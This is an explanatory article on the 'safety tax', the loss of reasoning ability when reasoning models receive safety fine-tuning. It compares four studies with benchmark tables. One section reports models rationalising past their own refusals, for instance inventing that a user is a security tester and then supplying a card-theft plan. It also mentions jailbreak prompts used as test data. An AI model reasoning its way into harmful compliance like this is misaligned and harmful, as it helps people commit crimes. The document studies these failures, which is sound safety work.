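# Does safety training make reasoning models worse at reasoning?

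## Reasoning models, safety training and the measures used

A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, with downloadable weights, in January 2025. These models solve far more problems in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming than earlier chatbots. Their developers also want them to refuse harmful requests, and often train for that in a later stage. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that this later training made several models worse at reasoning, and they called the loss a "safety tax". Other teams have since measured a loss of about one point or none, while the largest reported losses are around thirty points.

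### How a model learns to reason

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) see no obvious difference in architecture between reasoning models and the chat models they grew out of. The difference is in the training. Both begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. Developers then turn it into a chat model through instruction tuning, which uses questions paired with good replies to teach the format, the tone and the habit of answering. Reasoning training follows instruction tuning or sometimes replaces it, and it rewards or demonstrates working through problems at length.

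On a set of competition problems from 2024, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8% of them. GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model from OpenAI, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. A reasoning model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, usually sits between a pair of "think" tags before the answer. A response therefore has two parts, and either can contain harmful content.

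One way to produce this behaviour is reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good responses it writes itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, trained with RL alone, without examples of good reasoning. Simple rules determined the reward. A maths answer had to match the known result, a program had to pass its test cases, and the trace had to be inside its tags. During 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces also grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach.

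Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, is cheaper than reinforcement learning (RL). DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 800,000 samples generated with R1. For small models, this worked better than RL. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with RL. The distilled models range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Most are small enough for a university laboratory to work with, and research on the safety tax often uses them.

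Far less data can be enough. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started from 59,029 questions and kept 1,000 for their quality, difficulty and variety. They paired each with a trace from a Google model and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on the result for 26 minutes. Its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. A week later they replaced the traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1, and the new model, s1.1, scored 56.7%. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, got 57.1% with 817 problems. They argue that the model already learned the mathematics in pretraining, so a few well-chosen demonstrations only have to show how to use it. The s1 result fits this explanation rather well, because the model seems to have learned a way of working more than a body of facts from a first training set in which only 53.6% of the solutions were correct, by the project's own grader.

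If a thousand training examples can bring out long reasoning, the same number of a different kind might disrupt it.

### Why a safety stage follows

Most reasoning models start from a chat model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. Reasoning training tends to make the model refuse them less often, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Huang and colleagues gave 1,000 harmful prompts to a Qwen chat model and to three reasoning models built from it. The chat model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the prompts, compared with 29.5% for LIMO, 50.7% for the distilled DeepSeek model and 60.4% for s1.1.

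Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found a still larger jump with different prompts and a wider range of models. Nine reasoning models, trained on tasks such as maths and code by imitation, RL or both, gave unsafe answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with under 5% for the models they were trained from. Asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, s1.1 wrote in its trace that the user might be a security professional testing defences, though nothing in the prompt suggested this, and then supplied the plan. In more than 85% of such cases, the trace also correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal, so the models could often still recognise harm. Yong and Bach conclude that reasoning training makes models more compliant. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Backfires*, put more weight on forgetting. They found that reasoning and safety become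 entangled during training in the neurons most important for safety, and that the degree of entanglement correlates with how much safety behaviour the model loses.

Some of the effect may come from writing a trace rather than from the training. The Qwen3 models have a switch that turns thinking on or off without changing the weights, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used it to separate the two. With thinking on, the share of unsafe answers rose at all four model sizes tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. These rises are small compared with the ones above, which suggests that changes to the weights account for most of the effect, though the comparison is loose because the models, prompts and judges all differ.

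Hence the separate safety stage. Huang and colleagues describe the whole process as a pipeline of two stages:

1. Reasoning training turns a chat model into a reasoning model, with higher accuracy and weaker refusals.
2. Safety fine-tuning trains that reasoning model on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and the result goes to users.

For the first stage, the researchers downloaded models that were already trained. For the second, they trained the models on 1,000 safety examples in five passes, trying two kinds of data. Direct refusal data pair a harmful prompt with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal. Safety reasoning data contain a longer trace that works through the request before the model answers. The researchers took their safety reasoning data from *SafeChain* (2025), a dataset designed to make reasoning models safer without weakening their reasoning.

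The pipeline is a simplification, as its designers acknowledge, and among other things it leaves out reasoning training during the safety stage. DeepSeek-R1 went through four stages: fine-tuning on a few thousand example traces, RL on reasoning problems, another round of fine-tuning on mixed material, and a last round of RL for helpfulness and harmlessness. For that last round, DeepSeek built a safety reward model, a separate network that scores responses, from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The same round also continued to reward correct maths and code. In the simplified pipeline, the second stage contains only safety examples, so nothing in it trains the model to keep reasoning well. A loss of reasoning ability found with this pipeline may therefore not occur in a model whose developer mixes safety and reasoning training.

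### Three training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses word by word. For a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, training lowers the quantity

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token. The sum falls as the model finds the target text more likely. Every token counts, including phrasing the model would never have produced by itself, and the training pushes hardest exactly where the model finds the target most surprising. Researchers call the gap between the target text and the model's own way of writing a distribution shift.

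Reinforcement learning leaves the wording to the model. The version DeepSeek used, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and scores each with a reward $r_i$. It then compares each response with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage, $A_i$, more likely and the others less likely. For example, if four responses in a group of 16, the number DeepSeek used, are right and earn 1 while the other twelve are wrong and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. To prevent abrupt changes, two further terms cap the size of each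 update and penalize drift from a reference copy of the model.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts which numbers either of these two methods may change. It freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to a weight matrix $W$. Training adjusts only $B$ and $A$, and the model computes with $W + BA$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, but LoRA with rank 8 trains only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Engineers adopted the method mainly to save memory. The rank also limits the number of independent directions in which the weights can move, so LoRA has become a candidate for training a model to refuse requests while changing little else.

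### The safety tax as a quantity

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give a formal definition. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the reasoning model before safety training and $\theta$ the weights afterwards. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average reward the model earns on harmless reasoning problems. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then $J$ is just expected accuracy. The safety tax is

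$$T = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr),$$

the positive part of the drop. The point of comparison is the reasoning model, not the chat model it came from. A model can pay a heavy tax and still reason better than the chat model did.

In a hypothetical example, a reasoning model scores 50% on a maths test, 60% on a science test and 90% on a coding test before safety fine-tuning, and 44%, 62% and 89% afterwards. The tax is 6 points in maths and 1 in coding. The definition counts only losses, so the two-point gain in science gives a tax of 0. The overall tax therefore depends on the averaging method. The mean of the three taxes is 2.3 points, but the mean accuracy falls from 66.7% to 65.0%, a tax of 1.7 points. The mean of the separate taxes is never lower than the tax on the mean accuracy, and it is higher whenever some scores rise while others fall.

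$J$ is also an ideal quantity, an expectation over every problem of the relevant kind and every response the model might write. Researchers have only a score on a finite test, and some of the usual tests are very small.

### The tests

| Benchmark | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | School competition maths; every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 | 30 problems |
| MATH-500 | Competition maths of varying difficulty | 500 problems |
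| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics | 198 questions |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems from contest and practice websites | Depends on the dates chosen |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions to complete | 164 problems |
| StrongREJECT | Plainly harmful requests | 313 prompts |
| WildJailbreak | Harmful requests, some direct and some in disguise, with harmless counterparts | About 262,000 training examples and a smaller test set |
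| BeaverTails | Questions and answers with safety labels | More than 300,000 pairs |
| XSTest | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with harmful counterparts | 250 harmless, 200 harmful |

The first five measure reasoning, and a program can mark them by comparing the final answer with the key or running the code against test cases. GPQA Diamond is hard enough that experts with doctorates in the relevant subject scored 69.7%. Each problem on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a drop of that size can result from one more wrong answer, while the same drop on MATH-500 would take 16 or 17.

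The harmful prompts come from StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak and BeaverTails. Researchers seldom use all of the two large collections, WildJailbreak and BeaverTails. Huang and colleagues, for example, tested with 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails. A model that refused every request would look perfectly safe on all three, so researchers also use XSTest to measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. XSTest includes questions like how to kill a Python process, where "kill" means stopping a program.

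Harmful requests have no answer key, so researchers use a judge model to assess the responses. A typical judge is Meta's Llama Guard, a language model trained to read a prompt and response, label the response safe or unsafe, and name the category of harm if it is unsafe. The share of responses labelled unsafe is the harmful score, which some papers call the attack success rate or unsafe rate, and the share labelled safe is the safety rate. Other judges grade on a scale. Yong and Bach used a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), with a threshold of 2 to convert the grades into binary labels. DeepSeek had GPT-4o sort responses into safe, unsafe and rejected, treating a flat refusal as somewhere between safe and unsafe, and found that GPT-4o agreed with human assessors on over 95% of a sample.

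Judges can be wrong, and they can disagree with each other. When DeepSeek tried to reproduce results on another set of harmful prompts, a judge built on an older 13-billion-parameter Llama model proved unreliable, and the company switched to GPT-4o. Latif and colleagues used several judges and warn that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable. Two models with a harmful score of 60% in different papers may therefore behave quite differently. Before-and-after comparisons that use a single judge are more reliable.

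The part of the response that the judge reads also matters. Yong and Bach scored only the final answer. Latif and colleagues also scored the reasoning trace, because a model can give harmful instructions in its trace and then decline in its answer, and anyone running an open model can read both. They also reported how often the model reached an answer. A model that reaches its length limit mid-trace has neither given a harmful answer nor refused.

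## Before-and-after tests of safety fine-tuning

Between February and April 2025, four research teams downloaded trained reasoning models, fine-tuned them on safety examples, and ran the same tests before and after. All four used SFT, but they used different numbers of examples from different writers, and some trained much more intensively than others. Three teams reported almost no loss in reasoning ability. Huang and colleagues, who used the highest learning rate and the crudest examples, found that reasoning scores fell by up to 31 points.

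### SafeChain and its control set

At the start of 2025, most safety datasets paired prompts with short replies without reasoning traces. *SafeChain* built a dataset of replies in the style of a reasoning model. It drew 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, in equal numbers from four categories: direct harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless counterparts of each. R1-70B, the largest of the distilled DeepSeek models, answered every prompt five times. *SafeChain* kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random. This produced 40,000 examples. Generating the responses took about 258 million tokens and cost around $200.

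The team had first checked Llama Guard against human judgement. They hand-labelled 360 responses by six reasoning models to harmful requests and dropped the ambiguous ones, which left 272. Llama Guard agreed with the human label on 88.2% of these, compared with 80.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 70.2% for a simple search for refusal phrases. Requiring five safe verdicts on the same prompt gave some protection against Llama Guard's mistakes.

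The first version of *SafeChain* reports that 22,112 examples, more than half of the finished dataset, answer harmless prompts. A model trained on the dataset is therefore still trained on helpful answers while it learns to refuse. However, the filter removes every prompt on which R1-70B gave even one answer that Llama Guard judged unsafe, so the remaining examples cover only prompts that R1-70B could already answer safely and reliably. That probably limits how much safety another model can learn from them.

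For comparison, the team built a control set by pairing the same 40,000 prompts with safe answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model that doesn't write a reasoning trace. They trained two distilled DeepSeek models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, on each dataset. They made two passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.00001, which sets how far the weights move at each update.

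The table gives accuracy in percent on six reasoning tests, followed by the safety rate on two sets of harmful prompts. GSM8K contains school maths word problems, and MBPP contains short Python exercises.

| Test | 7B before | 7B, control | 7B, SafeChain | 8B before | 8B, control | 8B, SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 75.7 | 79.5 | 74.1 | 69.7 | 74.1 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 70.0 | 83.2 |
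| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 45.1 | 51.2 | 54.9 |
| MBPP | 38.9 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.3 | 14.5 | 39.6 | 40.4 | 17.4 | 40.5 |
| StrongREJECT (safety) | 36.4 | 95.2 | 53.4 | 46.6 | 98.1 | 62.3 |
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 49.6 | 96.8 | 61.2 | 48.8 | 97.2 | 62.8 |

Fine-tuning on the GPT-3.5 answers, the control, cut accuracy on LiveCodeBench by more than half in both models, while fine-tuning on SafeChain barely changed it. The 8B model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 16.6 points with the control and 3.4 points with SafeChain.

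The other coding scores are harder to interpret. After training on the control set, the 7B model gained 23 points on HumanEval and lost 25 on LiveCodeBench. Better programming skill is unlikely to explain a gain on the easier test alongside a loss on the harder one. The HumanEval score probably started low because of how the model formatted or finished its answers before this training. The 8B model's rise on AIME, from 16.7% to 43.3%, is also weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because it represents only eight more problems solved, with one attempt at each.

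These swings dominate any average, so the averages are misleading. Over the six tests, SafeChain raised the mean score by 4.6 points at 7B and 5.8 points at 8B, while the control lowered the 7B mean by only 1.3 points. Someone who saw only these figures would conclude that SafeChain improves reasoning and that the GPT-3.5 answers do little harm to the 7B model. The LiveCodeBench and MATH-500 scores are better evidence for the team's claim that SafeChain preserves reasoning.

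SafeChain also improved safety much less than the control did. After training on it, the 7B model still gave unsafe responses to almost half of the StrongREJECT prompts, compared with about 5% after training on the control. This complicates the comparison, because a dataset that barely changes how a model handles harmful prompts may change the model less overall. Unlike SafeChain, the control also has no traces, and a different kind of model wrote it. It is unclear from this experiment which of these two differences caused the drop on LiveCodeBench.

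### Direct refusals and the safety tax

In March, Huang and colleagues tested SafeChain's claim on 32-billion-parameter models. They built a dataset called DirectRefusal by taking an existing collection of BeaverTails questions with refusals and adding the same one-line reasoning trace, "I should not answer this question!", before every refusal. In one example, the user writes "Say something bad", and the model responds with that trace followed by a polite refusal.

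Huang and colleagues restricted their 1,000 SafeChain examples to direct harmful requests, which excluded all the harmless prompts in the original dataset, so neither of their two datasets gave a model any practice at reasoning its way to a useful answer. In one of the SafeChain examples, a user asks for classified details of FBI investigations, and the reasoning trace has several paragraphs on the user's possible motives, the law and the harm a leak could do before it reaches a refusal.

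Training updated all the weights, with a learning rate of 0.00005, five times the rate in *SafeChain*. On eight Nvidia H200 processors, it took about ten minutes with DirectRefusal and fifteen with the longer SafeChain traces.

The main test used s1.1, which started with an average accuracy of 63.4% across AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500 and a harmful score of 60.4%. Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal lowered accuracy to 32.5% and the harmful score to 0.8%. Fine-tuning on the SafeChain subset lowered accuracy to 56.3% and the harmful score to 30.8%.

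The loss from DirectRefusal is far too large to be noise. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 91.6% to 48.8%, or 214 fewer right answers. After ten minutes of safety training, s1.1 scored lower on all three tests than the Qwen chat model it descends from, which averages 40.8% on them. The safety training therefore removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. On AIME, s1.1 solved 4 of 30 problems, down from 12 before the safety training, while the chat model had solved 5.

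Fine-tuning on the SafeChain subset lowered scores less, and most of the loss was on the harder tests. Scores fell by 4.2 points on MATH-500, 7.1 on GPQA Diamond and 10 on AIME, though the AIME drop amounts to only three problems.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two more reasoning models, the distilled DeepSeek model and LIMO, and measured reasoning only with GPQA Diamond. All figures are percentages.

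| Model | GPQA before | GPQA, DirectRefusal | GPQA, SafeChain subset | Harmful score before | Harmful score, DirectRefusal | Harmful score, SafeChain subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek distilled 32B | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO 32B | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

Every model lost at least 14 points on GPQA after training on DirectRefusal. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so a score of 35% is only ten points better than guessing. With the SafeChain subset, results varied much more between models. The DeepSeek model lost about one point, or two questions, but became only slightly safer. Huang and colleagues suggest that its accuracy fell less because another distilled DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain traces, so the training text resembled its own. LIMO lost eight points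 of accuracy and became no safer, with its harmful score rising by one point.

That last result fits badly with the idea that models trade reasoning for safety, because LIMO lost reasoning ability without becoming safer. Huang and colleagues write that the trade-off "seems to be" unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but the LIMO result shows that the amount of reasoning lost for a given gain in safety is not fixed. They also used the same learning rate and number of passes throughout. Their experiment shows that a short, ordinary-looking safety stage can badly damage a model's reasoning, but they did not test whether a gentler version might have done less damage. They left RL to future work.

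An experiment in *SafeChain* suggests why DirectRefusal works so well on harmful prompts. Without any training, *SafeChain* opened each response with a fixed thought that the model could answer without thinking much, then closed the trace and let the model write its answer. This raised the 32B distilled model's safety rate on StrongREJECT from 50.5% to 99.7%, so cutting the trace short was enough to restore that model's refusals. DirectRefusal trains a model to cut its own traces short. If the model also does this on maths problems, it loses the long working that reasoning training gave it. Huang and colleagues did not report the length of traces on maths problems after training, so their results cannot confirm that this happens.

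Huang and colleagues give one example of the models' traces on a mildly improper request, for a Spanish swear word beginning with f. The original s1.1 reasoned for more than 700 words and found one. After fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, the model wrote its one-line trace and refused. After fine-tuning on the SafeChain subset, it still reasoned at length, but wrongly concluded that Spanish had no direct equivalent beginning with f and offered some other swear words. The judge labelled that answer harmful as well. Huang and colleagues think the wrong answer may reflect weaker reasoning, though one question is weak evidence for that.

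### A thousand examples with written policies

By April, greater safety seemed to require a greater loss of reasoning ability. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this tradeoff with better training examples. Following s1 and LIMO, they guessed that a small, carefully chosen dataset would be enough for safety too.

They began with 529,816 harmful requests from 18 existing collections. Some came from people, some from language models and some from templates. They removed duplicates, near-duplicates and requests that closely resembled the test prompts, which left 40,961. GPT-4o then sorted these into eight categories of harm, such as privacy violations, self-harm and misinformation.

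Wang and colleagues wrote a safety policy for each category, based on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy has an objective and a set of rules for responding. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each request together with the policy for its category, and R1 generated a trace and an answer. In one example, a user wants to find witnesses' addresses in order to threaten them. In the trace, R1 identifies the harassment policy, finds the rule that requires a refusal, considers whether to offer any other information, and decides against it. The approach follows deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

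GPT-4o next scored every example from 0 to 10 on three points: whether the response was safe, whether the trace applied only the relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was sound and matched the answer. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three. To reduce these to 1,000 without losing variety, the team calculated for each example $x$ the share $p_s(x)$ of the remaining examples that came from the same source, and the share $p_c(x)$ in the same category of harm. The discard score was

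$$P_{\text{discard}}(x) = p_s(x)\,p_c(x)$$

if both shares were at least average, and zero otherwise. They repeatedly removed the example with the highest score. Suppose one example belongs to a source that supplies 30% of the remaining data and a category that makes up 20%. Its score is 0.06, and it goes before an example whose shares are 20% and 15%, with a score of 0.03. An example from a rare category scores zero, even if its source is common.

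Wang and colleagues trained five distilled DeepSeek models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on the result. Like Huang and colleagues, they updated all the weights and made five passes over 1,000 examples, but their learning rate was 0.00001, a fifth of Huang's. Training consisted of 40 updates, which took 45 minutes for the 8B model on eight Nvidia A5000 processors.

The average safety rate over four sets of harmful prompts rose from between 35.8% and 68.4% to between 90.3% and 96.1%. The small models gained most because they started lowest. Reasoning accuracy, averaged over five tests, fell by 1.2 points at 1.5B, 3.0 at 7B, 1.1 at 8B and 1.4 at 14B, but rose by 1.3 points at 32B. The average loss over the five sizes was 1.1 points, which Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) repeat in the conference version of *STAR-1*.

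The individual scores vary much more than the averages. On GPQA Diamond, the changes at the five sizes were +4.6, −4.6, −3.0, −5.5 and +5.0 points. HumanEval scores fell by 5.5 points at 14B and rose by 7.4 at 32B. AIME scores fell by two problems at three sizes, stayed the same at one and rose by one problem at the other. These are small tests, and the models had one attempt at each question. For a model that gets about half of the 198 GPQA questions right, the random choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 3.6 points.

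Scores changed much less on the two larger tests. The changes ranged from −2.0 to +1.2 points on MATH-500 and from −1.3 to +1.2 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of 12,102 questions in 14 subjects. MMLU-Pro depends heavily on knowledge, so its scores might hold steady even if the chain of thought got weaker. Excluding it raises the mean loss across the five model sizes from 1.1 points to about 1.5. Either way, the data rule out a collapse like the one Huang and colleagues saw with DirectRefusal. They are consistent with a small loss, and for the largest model, with no loss.

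The scores also support the suspicion about the HumanEval result in *SafeChain*. Wang and colleagues measured the 7B model at 73.8% on HumanEval before safety training, while *SafeChain* reported 39.0% for the same model. No kind of safety training improved the 7B model's score from the higher starting point.

#### SafeChain at two sizes

To test whether their care with the data mattered, Wang and colleagues also trained the 1.5B and 7B models on SafeChain, once with all 40,000 examples and once with a random 1,000. A random sample should keep roughly the original mix of harmful and harmless prompts, which Huang and colleagues' subset did not.

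Fine-tuning on STAR-1's 1,000 examples made the models much safer. At 7B, the average safety rate was 93.3%, compared with 67.1% after training on 1,000 SafeChain examples and 70.6% after training on all 40,000. At 1.5B, it was 90.3%, compared with 66.1% and 71.3%. Using all of SafeChain instead of 1,000 examples added only about four points on average, which still left the models about twenty points below those trained on STAR-1.

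The training set that best preserved reasoning depended on the model. The 7B model scored 60.4% before safety training, 60.6% after training on 1,000 SafeChain examples, 59.7% after 40,000, and 57.4% after STAR-1. The 1.5B model started at 44.2% and lost the least with STAR-1, scoring 43.0%, compared with 41.3% after the smaller SafeChain set and 40.0% after the larger one.

Wang and colleagues average scores across the two models and report that STAR-1 (50.2%) preserves reasoning about as well as the full SafeChain (49.9%). The same average for the 1,000 SafeChain examples is 51.0%, slightly higher than both. STAR-1 is still the better choice for anyone who wants a safe model.

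To test the filter, the team picked another 1,000 of the 40,961 examples, with an average GPT-4o score of 7.7 instead of 10. At 7B, training on these gave a safety rate of 83.9%, more than nine points lower than with the top-scoring examples, but almost the same reasoning accuracy, at 57.7%. At 1.5B, the lower-scoring examples gave both lower safety (76.0%) and lower reasoning accuracy (41.6%). The filter therefore seems to mainly affect safety.

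#### STAR-1 without traces

Wang and colleagues then deleted the traces from STAR-1 and trained on the prompts and answers alone. This could have answered the question that the SafeChain control left open, since the answers now came from the same writer and only the traces were missing. But the team reported only safety scores for these models, so the experiment does not show whether removing the traces harmed reasoning.

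Without traces, the safety rate after training was 54.1% instead of 90.3% at 1.5B, 79.2% instead of 93.3% at 7B, and 89.5% instead of 94.6% at 8B. In the two earlier studies, by contrast, the examples without real reasoning had produced the safest models. The difference may be due to quantity and format. The SafeChain control had 40,000 examples, enough to change how a model responds even without traces, and DirectRefusal included a one-line trace, so the model learned exactly what to write between its "think" tags. A thousand answers without traces may be too few to change how a model responds, and they don't show it what to write between the tags. The gap also shrank as the models grew, and Wang and colleagues did not run this test on anything larger than 8B.

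Unlike the reasoning models, ordinary chat models were safer after training on the bare answers than on the traces. The 7B Qwen chat model reached a safety rate of 97.5% with the bare answers and 93.8% with the traces, and the 8B Llama chat model reached 97.7% and 91.4%. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that each kind of model learns safety best from text in its own format.

They also added a small number of harmless requests (up to 915) that resembled the harmful ones, with traces and answers from R1, mainly to reduce over-refusal. Average reasoning accuracy over two models rose from 56.3% to 57.2%, and the safety rate fell by 3.7 points. The 0.9-point gain in accuracy is within the noise of these tests, though a gain is what one would expect if harmless examples help a model keep its reasoning ability.

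### Fifteen thousand refusals from R1

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked on the same five distilled models at about the same time and made the strongest claim of the four teams. In the subtitle of *RealSafe-R1*, they say they achieved safety "without compromising reasoning capability".

Zhang and colleagues started from a pattern that Yong and Bach also describe, in which DeepSeek-R1 often recognised a dangerous request in its trace but helped anyway. For example, when asked how to organise a large event without the police finding out, it considered the ethical and legal problems, then recommended encrypted messaging and private invitations. The researchers concluded that R1 already recognised the risks but lacked a clear instruction about how to respond to them.

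Zhang and colleagues first tried giving R1 detailed safety policies, as in deliberative alignment, but R1 sometimes avoided the stricter rules by assigning a request to a more permissive category. Wang and colleagues had used policies successfully, but they discarded about 94% of their examples, keeping only those with a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues chose a simpler method. They used only prompts that clearly deserved a refusal, and told R1 to look for illegal or unethical requests while thinking and to refuse them plainly. They then discarded any response without an explicit refusal. This left 10,000 examples with direct harmful requests and 5,000 with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

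Of the four studies, this one used the gentlest training. It made one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.000005, which is half the rate in *SafeChain* and *STAR-1* and a tenth of the rate Huang and colleagues used. Each update used 128 examples, so the pass took fewer than 120 updates.

The models became much safer after training. On StrongREJECT's scale of 0 to 1, lower scores mean less useful help with a harmful request. The five models scored between 0.25 and 0.62 on the plain prompts before training, and all scored 0.00 afterward. Two automated attacks that reword the request still had some success against the 32B model, with scores of 0.27 and 0.10, down from 0.73 and 0.61. The improvement was smaller on harmful prompts from real chat logs, where the 32B model's rate of full compliance fell from 49.8% to 31.8%. The models also refused many more harmless requests after training.

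Zhang and colleagues measured general ability by averaging scores on five tests: MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and TruthfulQA. They sampled several responses to each problem and averaged the results, which should make their scores vary less than scores from a single attempt. The reported average rose after safety fine-tuning at four of the five model sizes.

Unlike the other benchmarks, TruthfulQA requires little extended reasoning. Its 817 questions test whether a model repeats common falsehoods. After safety training, TruthfulQA scores rose at every model size, by 3.1 points at 1.5B and by 6.4 to 7.6 points in the larger models. These gains are large enough to mask losses on other benchmarks. LiveCodeBench scores fell at every size after the same training.

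The averages in the table are recalculated from the individual scores, because four of the averages printed in *RealSafe-R1* differ by about 0.4 points from the averages of the scores in its rows. The middle columns leave out TruthfulQA.

| Model | Change in average of five tests | Average of four reasoning tests, before | Average of four reasoning tests, after | Change | Change on LiveCodeBench |
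|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | −0.9 | 40.76 | 38.82 | −1.9 | −1.8 |
| 7B | +0.6 | 59.54 | 58.51 | −1.0 | −3.6 |
| 8B | +0.6 | 55.36 | 54.55 | −0.8 | −3.0 |
| 14B | +2.4 | 67.99 | 69.15 | +1.2 | −1.8 |
| 32B | +0.7 | 70.98 | 69.92 | −1.1 | −0.6 |

Four of the five models improve on average when TruthfulQA is included, but four get worse when it is excluded, and the mean change across the five sizes goes from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 0.7. The 14B model still improves without TruthfulQA, mostly because its AIME score rises by 4.8 points.

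All five models scored lower on LiveCodeBench after safety fine-tuning. This version of the test has 166 problems, and together the models solved 18 fewer than before, out of 830 attempts. No single drop would mean much, but if each model were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would fall only one time in 32, so there is probably a small real loss in coding. MATH-500 scores hardly changed, and four of the five rose slightly. AIME scores fell by 3 to 6 points at three of the model sizes.

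The claim in the subtitle is therefore nearly right. The models' refusals improved greatly, while their reasoning scores fell by only about one point, compared with the 31 points Huang and colleagues found with DirectRefusal. Zhang and colleagues have weaker evidence for their explanation of this result than for the result itself. They credit the source of the examples, since R1 wrote both the refusals and the text from which the distilled models had originally learned to reason. But they did not test this by training on the same prompts with answers from another source, and the very low learning rate could account for part of the result.

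In one direct comparison, the 8B model trained on SafeChain scored 40.5% on AIME, compared with 50.6% for the model without that training. *SafeChain* had instead reported a rise from 16.7% to 43.3%.

### The four studies side by side

The reasoning changes below are in percentage points, averaged over each study's own tests, excluding TruthfulQA for RealSafe-R1. The SafeChain averages include the doubtful gains on HumanEval. The studies used different prompts and judges, so the safety figures are comparable only within a row or between rows from the same study.

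| Study and safety data | Models | Examples | Passes and learning rate | Change in reasoning | Safety before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeChain*: traces and answers from R1-70B | 7B, 8B | 40,000, including 22,112 with harmless prompts | 2 passes, 0.00001 | +4.6, +5.8 | StrongREJECT safety rate 36.4% to 53.4%, 46.6% to 62.3% |
| *SafeChain* control: GPT-3.5 answers without traces | 7B, 8B | 40,000, same prompts | 2 passes, 0.00001 | −1.3, −6.3 | StrongREJECT safety rate 36.4% to 95.2%, 46.6% to 98.1% |
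| Huang and colleagues: DirectRefusal | s1.1-32B | 1,000, all harmful prompts | 5 passes, 0.00005 | −30.9 | Harmful score 60.4% to 0.8% |
| Huang and colleagues: SafeChain subset | s1.1-32B | 1,000, all harmful prompts | 5 passes, 0.00005 | −7.1 | Harmful score 60.4% to 30.8% |
| Wang and colleagues: STAR-1, policy-based traces from R1 | Five, 1.5B to 32B | 1,000, all harmful prompts | 5 passes, 0.00001 | −3.0 to +1.3 | Average safety rate 35.8–68.4% to 90.3–96.1% |
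| Zhang and colleagues: RealSafe-R1, refusals from R1 | Five, 1.5B to 32B | 15,000, all harmful prompts | 1 pass, 0.000005 | −1.9 to +1.2 | StrongREJECT score 0.25–0.62 to 0.00 |

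## Why similar tests report different losses

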